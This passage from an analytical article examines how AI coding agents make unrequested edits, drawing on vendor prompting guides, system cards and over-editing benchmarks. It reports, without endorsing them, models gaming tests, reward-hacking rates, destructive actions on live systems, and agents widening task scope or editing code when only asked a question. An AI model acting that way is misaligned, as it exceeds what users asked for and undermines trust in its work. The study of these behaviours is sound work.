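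User testing had missed the test gaming because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic found it with automated classifiers, programs that searched the training transcripts for signs of it. Extra edits were common enough for users to complain within a month, so Anthropic may have seen them before launch and not considered them worth reporting. It may also have missed them because its tests counted any patch that solved the problem as a success. The two documents don't show which explanation is right.

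### Asking Claude 4 for extra initiative

Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025. In the prompting guide, it said it had trained the models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, and that customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behaviour of previous models might have to ask for it. Anthropic came close to acknowledging that earlier models did more than people requested, but it presented this as behaviour customers might miss.

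The guide therefore explains how developers moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet can get more from the newer model. For example, a developer who wants a full-featured analytics dashboard should ask for as many relevant features as possible, because asking for a dashboard may no longer be enough. The same change helps developers who have had to remove features they didn't want.

Anthropic warned that the Claude 4 models sometimes created new files, especially Python scripts, as a "temporary scratchpad" while they worked. For example, an agent might write a script that prints ten invoice dates and then leave it in the repository. Anthropic thought such files could improve the result, so it didn't recommend forbidding them. Its sample instruction tells the model to remove temporary files at the end of the task.

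### The warning about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic's general guide to current Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, warns in a section headed "Overeagerness" that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have "a tendency to overengineer". It says they create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. An abstraction here is general-purpose code that covers several cases, such as a date helper meant for every document the shop might print.

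Anthropic sells these models, and its admission closely matches what users of other Claude models had described, so it is good evidence that the tendency is real. Anthropic gives no rate and no comparison with other models, so the admission doesn't show how common the tendency is. Anthropic does tell readers of the guide to treat advice that names a model "as measured on that model", so it may have figures that it left out.

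The guide includes a sample instruction for developers who see this behaviour. It tells the model to make only changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary, and then sets rules for scope, documentation, defensive code and abstractions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has a shorter version for a newer model, intended to prevent "unrequested tidying or refactoring". The two versions would apply to the shop's patch roughly as follows:

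| Extra edit in the shop | Sample instruction for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Sample instruction for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New variable name, reformatting | A bug fix doesn't call for cleanup of nearby code | The same |
| Helper function | No helpers for "one-time operations" | A one-off operation rarely needs a helper |
| Option for each customer | No extra settings, and no design for imagined future needs | No design for imagined future needs |
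| Input check | No validation for situations that can't happen | The same |
| New library, changed `receipt_date` | Only the general rule about necessary changes | No specific rule |

The rule on input checks is hard to apply because the agent must know whether an order can lack a date, and the code may not show this. Both versions allow checks at system boundaries, where data arrives from users or outside services. The shop's stored orders are internal data, but customers may have typed them into a web form, so careful programmers could disagree about whether the check belongs there.

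The general guide also has a sample instruction against gaming tests, placed directly after the one against overengineering. It requires a general solution that works for all valid inputs, which is a sensible remedy for code that handles only 9 March. But it also requires the solution to be "robust, maintainable, and extendable". Extendable code is ready for later needs, and the instruction against overengineering rules out designing for those. A developer who copies both instructions could be requesting and forbidding the customer option at the same time.

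Anthropic also offers two opposite instructions for requests whose intent is unclear. One tells the model to make the changes by default, and the other tells it to research and recommend until the user clearly asks for an edit. The Cursor users who got edits in reply to questions would have wanted the second. Someone who types "can you suggest some changes" and expects finished code may want the first, because Anthropic says its latest models sometimes respond to that wording with only suggestions.

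The general guide treats riskier actions separately. Anthropic warns that, without guidance, Opus 4.6 may delete files, overwrite shared history or post to outside services. The sample instruction has the model ask before doing anything that is hard to reverse, but encourages it to edit local files freely. An agent could follow that instruction and still reformat an entire file without asking, since the user can undo the edit.

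### The guides for the Claude 5 generation

Anthropic links Fable 5's unrequested tidying to its effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks and works on a task. At higher effort, the model can gather more information and deliberate longer than routine work needs. Anthropic says higher effort also brings more rigorous results and better checking. A developer who lowers the setting to get smaller patches may lose some of the checking that would have found `invoice_month`.

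The Fable 5 instruction adds one rule to the earlier version, against using feature flags or compatibility shims when the model can simply change the code. A feature flag is a switch that turns new behaviour on or off, and a shim is a small piece of code that lets old uses of a function keep working. In the shop, a shim could give `invoice_month` the old date text so that nobody had to edit it. Under the new rule, the agent would edit `invoice_month` instead.

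That is probably better code, but it can mean changing more existing lines. If forty functions relied on the old text, avoiding a shim would require forty edits. Anthropic's instructions are mainly meant to produce simple code, whereas a reviewer who complains about over-editing often wants a small diff. The shop's one-line repair achieves both, but a larger change may not.

Fable 5 can also take unrequested actions outside the code. Anthropic's examples are drafting an email and creating backup Git branches. When a user is asking a question or thinking aloud, Anthropic's sample instruction is to report an assessment and stop. Cursor users had written similar rules more than a year earlier.

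According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model can add steps that nobody requested or use its own judgement about what the task should be. The recommended instruction begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended." Under this instruction, the model should mention a better approach in a sentence if it sees one, but continue with the task as the user gave it and finish all of it.

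The Opus 5 instruction doesn't list forbidden edits, so it is shorter but leaves more to the model's interpretation. An agent that treats the receipts as part of "the scope intended" could change `receipt_date` and still be following the instruction as it interpreted it.

Anthropic also tells developers to remove instructions that ask Opus 5 to verify its work, because the model already does so and reminders make it check too much. Some of the extra steps might therefore come from combining the model with a reminder that a developer wrote for an older one.

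The general guide lists topics on which each model differs from its predecessor. They include "literal instruction following" for Claude Sonnet 5, "initiative and scope" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and "code ownership" for Claude Fable 5.2. These labels suggest that Anthropic has to revisit scope with each release, so developers can't assume that instructions written for an older model still suit a newer one. The labels don't establish whether the newer models do more or less than they should.

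On its product page for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says the model "stays in scope", but it is describing business work such as spreadsheets, slides and documents. The Fable 5 guide makes almost the same claim about the same kind of work, then recommends, a few paragraphs later, an instruction against unrequested refactoring. Staying in scope on a spreadsheet task is therefore weak evidence about how a model edits a repository.

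OpenAI's guides also leave developers to set many of the limits on what an agent does. For coding agents built on GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that developers state explicitly which tests are expected, what counts as finished, and when the agent should continue or ask for help. In its later guide for GPT-6.2, OpenAI goes further and warns against unnecessary helper functions, as described earlier.

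### What the system cards measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 puts "reward hacking and overly agentic actions" under one heading, but the part on coding is about reward hacking. The part on overly agentic behaviour is about computer use through a graphical interface, where a model operates programs on a screen, rather than the unrequested edits users complain about. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 divides the subject the same way. A developer therefore couldn't use a score from the overly agentic part to predict how many needless lines to expect in a patch.

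Figures on reward hacking are just as easy to misread. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares the two models on this:

| Measure in the summary | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in coding, no instruction against it | 45% | 37.5% |
| Reward hacking in coding, with an instruction against it | 37.5% | 20% |
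| Reward hacking in a graphical interface, neutral instructions | 24% | 13.3% |
| Destructive actions on live systems | 8.2% | 0.8% |

Mythos Preview did better on every row, and the instruction against hacking helped it more than it helped Opus 4.6. These figures cover cheating on tests and deleting live data, so they don't show whether a model makes fewer unrequested edits. A model could stop doing both and still add an input check to every function, or restyle the billing file after fixing the dates.

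A model can also over-edit despite a favourable overall safety assessment from Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 calls the model broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour, yet Anthropic's prompting guide describes it as one of two models prone to overengineering. The card's assessment covers behaviour such as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and the ability to carry out sabotage. A needless configuration option is a much smaller problem. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, while the prompting guide says the model can widen the scope of a task.

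The prompting guides are more useful than the system cards for learning about patch size, even though they give no numbers. A developer could learn a lot about cheating and sabotage from the system cards and still be surprised when an agent changes forty files.

### Removing most of Claude Code's system prompt

Claude Code's system prompt is its built-in set of instructions to the model. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reported that the company had removed over 80% of this prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". He argued that the old prompt had constrained the models too much. In transcripts of internal sessions, Anthropic's staff found single requests that contained conflicting instructions, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and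 another not to add comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do it.

At least one of the replaced rules limited unrequested output by telling the model to write no comments by default and not to create planning documents unless the user wanted them. Shihipar acknowledges that this rule was wrong for some requests, but Anthropic accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt instead tells the model to write code that reads like the code around it, matching its "comment density, naming, and idiom".

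This would discourage an agent from adding long comments to a billing file that has none. It helps less with deciding whether to write something at all, because a needless helper function can match the surrounding code, and one more defensive check would match a file already full of them.

Whether Anthropic would have noticed an increase in unrequested edits depends on what its evaluations measure. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says the team starts by evaluating capability. It gives Claude a complete task and the full codebase, then checks whether Claude makes the right decisions, fixes the bugs fully and passes all the tests. The shop's oversized patch would probably do well by that standard, just as it passed the shop's single test.

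Wu said the team was also building evaluations of behaviour based on users' complaints. Her examples were Claude telling people it was time to sleep, and Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether it should continue, which is the opposite of overeagerness. She didn't mention an evaluation of extra edits, but she said the coverage was not complete, so the team may or may not have one.

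Anthropic's staff use Claude Code themselves and would probably notice if every small fix started to come with a large refactoring. A modest increase in unrequested edits would be easier to miss. Wu told Willison that people still review changes to the most critical parts of Claude Code, but that an automated reviewer increasingly handles the outer parts alone, so fewer people read the diffs where they might notice extra lines.

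"No measurable loss" is good evidence that the newest models still complete coding tasks with a much shorter prompt, but not that their patches stayed the same size. Anthropic could check patch size by running the same tasks with both prompts and comparing the lines and files changed, but Shihipar's article doesn't include that comparison. The patches may even have become smaller, since the old prompt also contained instructions that encouraged extra work. Wu mentioned an instruction to always verify front-end changes, even if the user had asked for a quick fix to some wording.

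Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an earlier prompt change whose harm showed up only in a broader set of evaluations. On 16 April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's messages. When users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every later change to the prompt, so the July cut should have had stricter testing. But a broader test of coding ability may still not measure patch size.

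The shorter prompt also follows advice that conflicts with Anthropic's sample instructions. Shihipar told Willison that the team now uses fewer prohibitions because Claude responds to them very strongly, which causes confusion when the user later asks for something else. But four of the eight sentences in the Fable 5 instruction against tidying begin with "Don't". A developer could reasonably leave the instruction out until they see unwanted edits, which is how Anthropic presents the version for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

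OpenAI similarly warns in its GPT-5.5 guide, as quoted by the blog gu-log (2026), that instructions written for earlier models can add noise or make answers "overly mechanical". This makes sense for instructions that spell out how to do a task, but a particular team's preference for small diffs may still need to be written down, even for a more capable model. A team that trims its CLAUDE.md file could delete the instruction that kept its pull requests short.

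Wu also said that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, and that older models still receive the full version. Two people using the same release of Claude Code may therefore have agents with quite different instructions. If one of them sees more unrequested edits after switching models, the cause may be the new model itself or Anthropic's removal of rules from its system prompt.

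## Experiments on single functions with a known smallest fix

Model makers warn about extra edits in their guides but don't report how common they are. To count them, a researcher has to compare the model's patch with the smallest one that would have worked, and for a real bug nobody can be sure what that is. Some researchers therefore break a working function themselves, so that the smallest fix is to undo the break.

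### Breaking a function that works

Suppose the shop has a function that adds up the prices on an invoice. In this invented example, a researcher changes one line so that the loop stops one item early:

```diff
 def invoice_total(prices):
     total = 0
-    for i in range(len(prices)):
+    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
         total += prices[i]
     return total
```

The function now leaves the last item off every invoice. Deleting `- 1` repairs it and changes only two tokens (a token here is a name, number, operator or punctuation mark in the code). Any other change a model makes is extra, because the function was correct without it.

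Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks this way from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with reference solutions and tests. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, flipping `True` to `False` or shifting a list index by one. They kept an altered function only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

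Each model received the problem statement and the broken function, followed by "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The instructions said to leave the function's documentation and argument list alone, but set no other limits. The word "complete" was a poor choice because a model could take it to mean that the function needs more code. The researchers also ran every model with a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, which reduced the extra edits. The results below are for the plain request unless stated otherwise.

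### Excess edit distance

The study's main measure is excess edit distance:

```text
excess = d(model, broken) - d(gold, broken)
```

"Gold" is the known smallest repair. For two versions of a function, d is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version.

For example, a broken function of 100 tokens might need two of them replaced. The gold repair is also 100 tokens long, so its distance from the broken code is 2/100, or 0.02. If a model fixes the bug but makes 30 token edits and returns a function of 120 tokens, the distance of its output is 30/120, or 0.25. The excess is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. If the model made only the gold repair, the excess would be zero.

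The researchers calculated this only for repairs that passed the tests. Otherwise, a model that returned the broken function untouched would look admirably restrained.

They also removed comments and formatting differences before comparing the code, so an agent that reformatted all eighty lines of the shop's billing file would add nothing to its score, though the reviewer would still have to read them. The score is a share of the function's length, so the same 30 edits would score much lower in a function of 300 tokens. The measure is better for comparing models on the same tasks than for estimating how much extra code a person has to review.

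A second measure, added cognitive complexity, scores new branches and nesting, which can make even a short patch hard to follow.

### Sixty lines for an off-by-one error

One task contained an off-by-one error like the one in the invoice total, where a boundary is one step away from where it should be. Changing one line fixed it, and Zhu and colleagues checked that this patch passed the task's five tests. GPT-5.4's patch also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60. The new code validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve.

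Five tests can't prove that 60 lines are useless, since some of the validation might catch bad input that the tests don't include. But the original function did none of this, and it counts as a correct solution in BigCodeBench. A reviewer in an ordinary repository would have no known correct solution to compare with and would have to think about each check.

Twenty models each tried to fix the same broken function five times. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug didn't require a large patch. Newer releases didn't always make smaller changes than the models they replaced.

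### How much models differ

The full comparison covers 50 settings, because the researchers ran many models both with and without reasoning, the extra text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. The average excess was 0.195. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 91% | 0.06 |
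| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 92% | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 84% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 86% | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 74% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 82% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 72% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 71% | 0.44 |

GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, although both repair most of the functions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing isn't simply a sign of weak coding ability. That seems right for GPT-5.5, but the models with the largest excess in this table also failed more often. This may be because rewriting a function creates more chances to change an output that the tests check. The table isn't enough to confirm this, because it includes the excess only for repairs that passed.

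Two results are surprising given the complaints and warnings described earlier. Cursor's users went back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they found it easier to control than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but here the older model has more than twice the excess. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.6 as prone to overengineering in its prompting guide, but that model has the smallest excess of all 50 settings.

The difference probably comes from what each kind of evidence covers. Anthropic warns of extra files, abstractions and options, and a ten-line function leaves little room for them. Cursor's users complained about agents that edited files in reply to a question or kept going after the work was done, and a model that returns one function and stops can't do either. The benchmark is good evidence of how much of a small function a model rewrites, but not of how many files an agent will touch.

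### Fault types, reasoning and model size

The researchers compared kinds of fault using a larger set with five broken versions of each problem. Faults in slices, which select part of a list, had the largest excess at 0.35, followed by list indexing and sort order at 0.24. Wrong comparisons, inverted conditions and faulty checks for edge cases were all close to 0.21. The result for slices is the least reliable, because the main set contains only three slice faults out of 568, compared with 75 for comparisons and 129 for edge-case checks.

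Slice faults were also among the easiest to repair, with 87% of attempts passing, so difficulty doesn't explain the large patches. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these faults are ambiguous. A wrong index could be a typing mistake or a sign that the whole function handles short lists badly. A model that acts on the second reading adds checks or replaces the surrounding calculation. In `invoice_total`, it might test for an empty list and convert each price to a number, when deleting `- 1` would have been enough.

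Developers can't rely on turning reasoning up or down to get smaller patches from every model. On functions that a model repaired both with and without reasoning, most of the models compared made slightly fewer extra edits with reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.7 made slightly more. In the overall averages, reasoning lowered the excess for Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.15 to 0.11 and raised it for GPT-5.4 from 0.33 to 0.39. GPT-5.5 stayed at 0.30 but added more branching with reasoning.

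Larger models weren't reliably better either. The Qwen2.5-Coder models differ mainly in size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The bigger ones generally repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest models repaired so few functions that their averages mean little.

### Whether reviewers agree with the measure

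A token count is useful only if it matches what bothers reviewers. Zhu and colleagues showed three developers 100 pairs of patches, each pair repairing the same function and passing its tests. The developers chose which patch in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code, without knowing which model had produced either patch.

Excluding ties, the majority of the three raters chose the patch with the lower excess edit distance in 94.8% of pairs for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added complexity matched their choices only about 70% of the time. The study was small and the raters were acquaintances of the researchers, but the agreement on edit distance is too strong to attribute to chance.

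For the study, one person inspected 100 passing repairs with a high excess to check whether they were reasonable alternatives to the gold repair. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes of another kind, and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits. A high excess is therefore a good reason to suspect over-editing, but about one in six such repairs would be wrongly flagged, and a second inspector might have classified some repairs differently.

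### How many of the edited lines were needed

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) also plants bugs in working programs, but it measures edits in lines. Edit-level precision is the share of a model's edited lines that needed editing. Bug-level recall is the share of planted bugs that the model fixed.

To judge one bug in a program that has several, the researchers correct all the others, insert the model's edit for this one and run the tests. They then look for the smallest part of that edit that still passes. Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and a model edits ten lines. It fixes the first bug with one line and the second with a roundabout fix that needs three. Recall is 100% because both bugs are fixed. If the researchers credited only one line per bug, precision would be 20%. They allow two additional lines per bug if the model's fix depends on them, so they credit four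 of the ten lines, and precision is 40%.

Their main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs. They told every model to make minimal edits, which makes the results harder to excuse:

| Model | Passed all tests | Recall | Precision | Precision with easy programs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 77.9% |
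| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 77.2% | 65.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% | 50.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests most often of the nine models in the study, but more than half of the lines it edited received no credit. Qwen3-Coder passed less often, but its edits were much more precise.

GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking pass more than 76% of the time with precision of 45% or less. This headline result partly reflects the researchers' decision to remove 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. With those programs put back, as the last column shows, precision is 50% and 56% for the two models, which is still poor, and the order of the models hardly changes.

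Both models have lower recall than pass rates, which is odd because a program with a bug left in it should fail. The matching procedure causes much of this gap. A model that restructures the program may remove a planted bug without making any edit that the procedure can match to it, so recall understates how many bugs are fixed by models that rewrite heavily.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues inspected passing patches that fixed every bug but also made unneeded edits. Only 7.8% had replaced the whole solution. In 66.8%, the model had made the right fix but also changed correct code nearby, for example by renaming variables or reordering statements. Another 1.9% had fixed real bugs that the reference solution contained, and the measure penalised them for it.

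They also tested whether models were reproducing solutions from their training data. Rewording the programs raised average precision by only about three points, so memorised solutions probably aren't the main cause.

The extra edits rarely caused failures under stricter tests. The researchers took 216 patches that had passed but differed from the reference and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four. Those four had lower average precision than the rest, which fits the idea that larger rewrites are riskier, but four cases are too few to establish it. For short, well-tested programs, the main harm of over-editing seems to be the extra time reviewers spend. The shop has only one test for its dates, so it has more reason to worry about undetected bugs.

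The two benchmarks give different results for simple faults. In an early trial, Chai and colleagues found that leading models reached at least 90% precision on bugs made by mechanical rules, such as swapping one operator for another. They therefore had language models write more plausible bugs. Zhu and colleagues used mechanical rules and still found a lot of over-editing. The instruction to make minimal edits may explain much of the difference, as may the two extra lines that Chai and colleagues allow for each bug. Anyone quoting a figure from either study should say what the model was told to do.

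### From single functions to agents

Most of these programs are short, which may make the models look more precise than they would on longer code. Chai and colleagues found that precision fell as programs got longer. The benchmark by Zhu and colleagues is also limited to single functions, because the model receives and returns only one. In the shop's patch, it could detect the new variable name and the input check, but not the changed `receipt_date`.

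They also built a smaller set of 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, nearly half of them in files from real repositories. On this set, GPT-5.5 passed more of the tests than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3% against 75.8%) but had lower precision (60.9% against 77.8%). The precision gap between the two models is therefore not limited to ten-line functions.

The use of planted bugs is another limitation. A real bug may come from a misunderstanding that runs through several functions, in which case the smallest patch may not be the best one. Chai and colleagues asked experienced programmers to tell the planted bugs from those in another collection, DebugBench, and the programmers did little better than guessing. But the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic, so this result shows only that the planted bugs resemble other artificial ones.

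The models in the main comparisons also answered only once, without running any code. An agent might over-edit less because it can run the tests, see that a one-line fix works, and stop. That would fit Simon Willison's remark on Hacker News.

The available evidence gives limited support to that hope. Chai and colleagues let models try up to three times on 500 of their programs, with test results and error messages after each attempt. The models fixed more bugs, but their precision stayed the same or fell in most cases. Claude Code was the most precise of the systems that received this feedback, at about 50%.

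The ETH SRI Lab tried an even simpler test, in which an agent gets a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. The right patch is empty, apart from any tests or documentation. No model left the code alone significantly more than half the time, and most did so in less than 30% of cases. The better models usually tried to reproduce the bug before editing. The test measures whether an agent questions a mistaken request as much as whether it over-edits. In the shop, either failure would leave somebody reviewing a patch for dates that were already correct.

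Curtail's *More bugs fixed* (2026) describes a test of 88 models on 18 planted bugs. The trade site ChannelNews summarises the result as about four unrequested changes for each bug fixed. Curtail sells a tool for catching such damage, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

Neither academic benchmark includes GPT-6.2 or the Claude 5 models, so the rankings cover only an earlier generation of models. Anyone can repeat the experiments on newer models by breaking the same functions again.

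## Whole patches compared with developers' own

A planted bug has a known smallest fix, but a bug in a real project usually doesn't, so the closest reference is the patch that the project's developers merged. Researchers can check whether the agent's patch is larger than the developers', or whether more of it was unnecessary. The two comparisons lead to quite different conclusions about how much agents over-edit.

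Both mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. Each task comes with the developers' patch and tests, and an agent solves the task if its patch passes the tests.

### How much larger agents' patches are

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 systems from the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2025. For each task a system solved, the researchers divided the number of lines its patch added and deleted by the same count for the developers' patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. The median system changed 121.78% more lines than the developers, or about 2.2 times as many. It also edited 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of independent paths through the code, which rises with each new branch.

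All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, from 18% more for Agentless to over 15,000% more for one from the company Zai. The paper's table shows that six systems added less complexity than the developers did and three added fewer net lines (additions minus deletions), although its summary suggests that the systems exceeded the developers on every measure.

The harness seems to have a large effect on patch size. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, Agentless changed 18% more lines than the developers and SWE-agent changed 1,009% more. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of steps, while SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compares these two systems and attributes SWE-agent's longer patches partly to the tests it adds. The two systems didn't solve the same tasks in the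 leaderboard data, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Luo and colleagues found that patches from systems that revise their work repeatedly averaged 406% more lines than developers' patches, against 96% more for other systems. Patches from the 12 systems that solved the most tasks averaged 223% more lines, against 118% more for the bottom 12. A few enormous patches raise these averages, so they exaggerate the typical difference. When a random patch from a system that revises is compared with one from a system that doesn't, the first is larger only 21 percentage points more often than it is smaller. Instructions to keep patches small made little difference. The researchers describe these findings as associations, since they didn't change one feature of a system while holding the rest constant.

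### What the size ratio counts

Part of the gap comes from how the benchmark stores tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench keeps the developers' changes to test files in a separate patch, which it uses for grading. A researcher who compares an agent's whole patch with the developers' fix therefore counts the agent's tests but not the developers'. If a developer and an agent in the shop both changed one line of `invoice_date` and added the same ten-line test, the agent's patch would appear eleven times as large.

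Luo and colleagues checked the patches by hand for tests and for reproduction scripts, short programs that an agent writes to trigger the bug. The developers' line counts leave out such edits, which explains the most extreme figures but not the whole difference. The four systems that changed over 1,000% more lines than the developers made such edits in at least 79% of the tasks they solved. But two of the best systems, Trae and Lingxi, made none and still changed 98% and 82% more lines than the developers.

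The averaging method also affects the result. Luo and colleagues divide the agent's patch size by the developer's for each task and then average the ratios, so a few extra lines on a very small fix have a large effect. Suppose a developer changes one line in one task and 100 in another, while an agent changes five and 100. The ratios are 5 and 1, which average 3, so the agent's patches are reported as 200% larger. Comparing the total lines changed, 105 against 101, gives a difference of 4%.

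*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison that removes tests, new files and everything not written in Python before comparing the two patches' lengths. This avoids penalising an agent for its tests, but it would also miss an unrequested module in a new file. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) counts files, lines and functions in patches by Claude Opus 4.6, but notes that patches with equal counts may change different files or have different designs.

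Developers' patches can be larger than an agent's. *MemRepair* (2026) describes a repair agent whose patches to large C++ projects averaged 24 changed lines, compared with 70 in the developers' patches, which often included cleanups or reorganised header files. On security bugs involving memory, the same agent wrote more than the developers, 17 lines compared with about 10, because it added explicit checks. The ratio between patch sizes therefore depends on how much the developers tidied as well as on what the agent did.

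### Reverting one block at a time

Goel and colleagues examined whether the extra edits were necessary. They studied 7,660 solved runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models. Of the runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, mostly building new features, in five programming languages.

Their method builds on delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt described in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002). Given an input that makes a program fail, delta debugging removes parts of it for as long as the failure persists, until only the parts that cause the failure remain. Goel and colleagues apply the same idea to a patch that works:

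1. They replay the agent's edits in order and record which step last wrote each line. If the result doesn't match the submitted patch exactly, they discard the run.
2. They split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
3. They sort the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
4. They revert one block, leave the others in place, and run the task's tests. If the tests now fail, the block was needed. They restore it and repeat this for the next block.
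5. They grade the code in the developers' patches the same way.

The tests in step 4 are the test oracle, the checks that decide whether a version of the code is acceptable. The resulting score is necessity precision:

```text
necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks
```

The paper illustrates this with an invented function, `parse_date`. Given an empty string, it raises an error when it should return `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The developers' fix adds two lines. The agent's patch has four blocks:

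| Block | Why the agent wrote it | Test after reverting only this block | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the input's type | To investigate the error | Passes | Unneeded |
| Debugging message | To investigate the error | Passes | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty string | To fix the bug | Fails | Needed |
| New name for a local variable | To polish the fix | Passes | Unneeded |

One of the four blocks is needed, so the necessity precision is 0.25. The agent also wrote a script to reproduce the error, but the script doesn't count because the agent deleted it before finishing.

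The researchers can't grade the agent's tests by reverting them on SWE-bench Verified, because the benchmark restores the test files before grading and so reverting a test never causes a failure. They therefore report tests separately and base their main comparison on code blocks.

### Three notions of a minimal patch

Goel and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "minimal". A patch is a global minimum if no other acceptable patch has fewer blocks, but proving this would mean trying an impractical number of combinations. A semantic minimum is the smallest change in the program's behaviour that satisfies a specification, but few projects have a specification precise enough to check this. A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single block makes it fail. Checking this takes only one test run per block. Necessity precision measures 1-minimality, and a patch scores 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal.

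A 1-minimal patch can still be much larger than it needs to be. Suppose the agent in the shop moves the corrected date format into a new helper function and has `invoice_date` call it. Reverting the helper leaves a call to a function that doesn't exist, and reverting the call brings back the old dates. Both blocks count as needed, although changing one line would have fixed the bug. Conversely, if two blocks each guard against the same crash, reverting either one alone doesn't make a test fail, so both count as unneeded even though the program needs one of them.

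Block size also affects the score. In the off-by-one task described earlier, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines when changing one would have been enough. If those lines formed a single block, reverting it would restore the bug, so the patch would score a perfect 1. Any passing patch with only one block scores 1 by definition, and half of the developers' patches have just one. Among patches with at least two blocks, the developers' average falls from 0.864 to 0.729 and the agents' from 0.887 to about 0.75.

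Necessity precision is therefore better at catching separate additions, such as the shop's input check, than an overlong fix. Excess edit distance, which Zhu and colleagues used on single functions, also counts every extra token inside the fix, so an agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### What the extra edits were

Goel and colleagues' results resemble those of the leaderboard study when patches are compared only by size. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' fix. The ratio falls to 1.09 when test files are excluded, and to 0.86 when only code is counted. In the median task, agents changed the same number of lines of code as the developers.

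The researchers count all test edits as extra, along with every other block that the tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits are to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and 5% to comments or formatting. Nobody graded the test edits, so the 61% doesn't show that they were superfluous.

The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' finished code to see whether the tests the agents had added were useful. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, the tests that already existed in the same files caught 46%, and the benchmark's tests caught 77%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

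But unneeded code can also lead to more tests. Among patches that contained unneeded code and edited tests, 38% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. If the shop's agent adds an option for each customer's date format and then tests it, the reviewer has to read both the option and its tests.

On DeepSWE, by contrast, code makes up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%, and a patch has about six times as many blocks. Someone who asks an agent for a new feature is therefore more likely to find extra code in the patch than someone who asks for a bug fix.

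### How much of the code was unneeded

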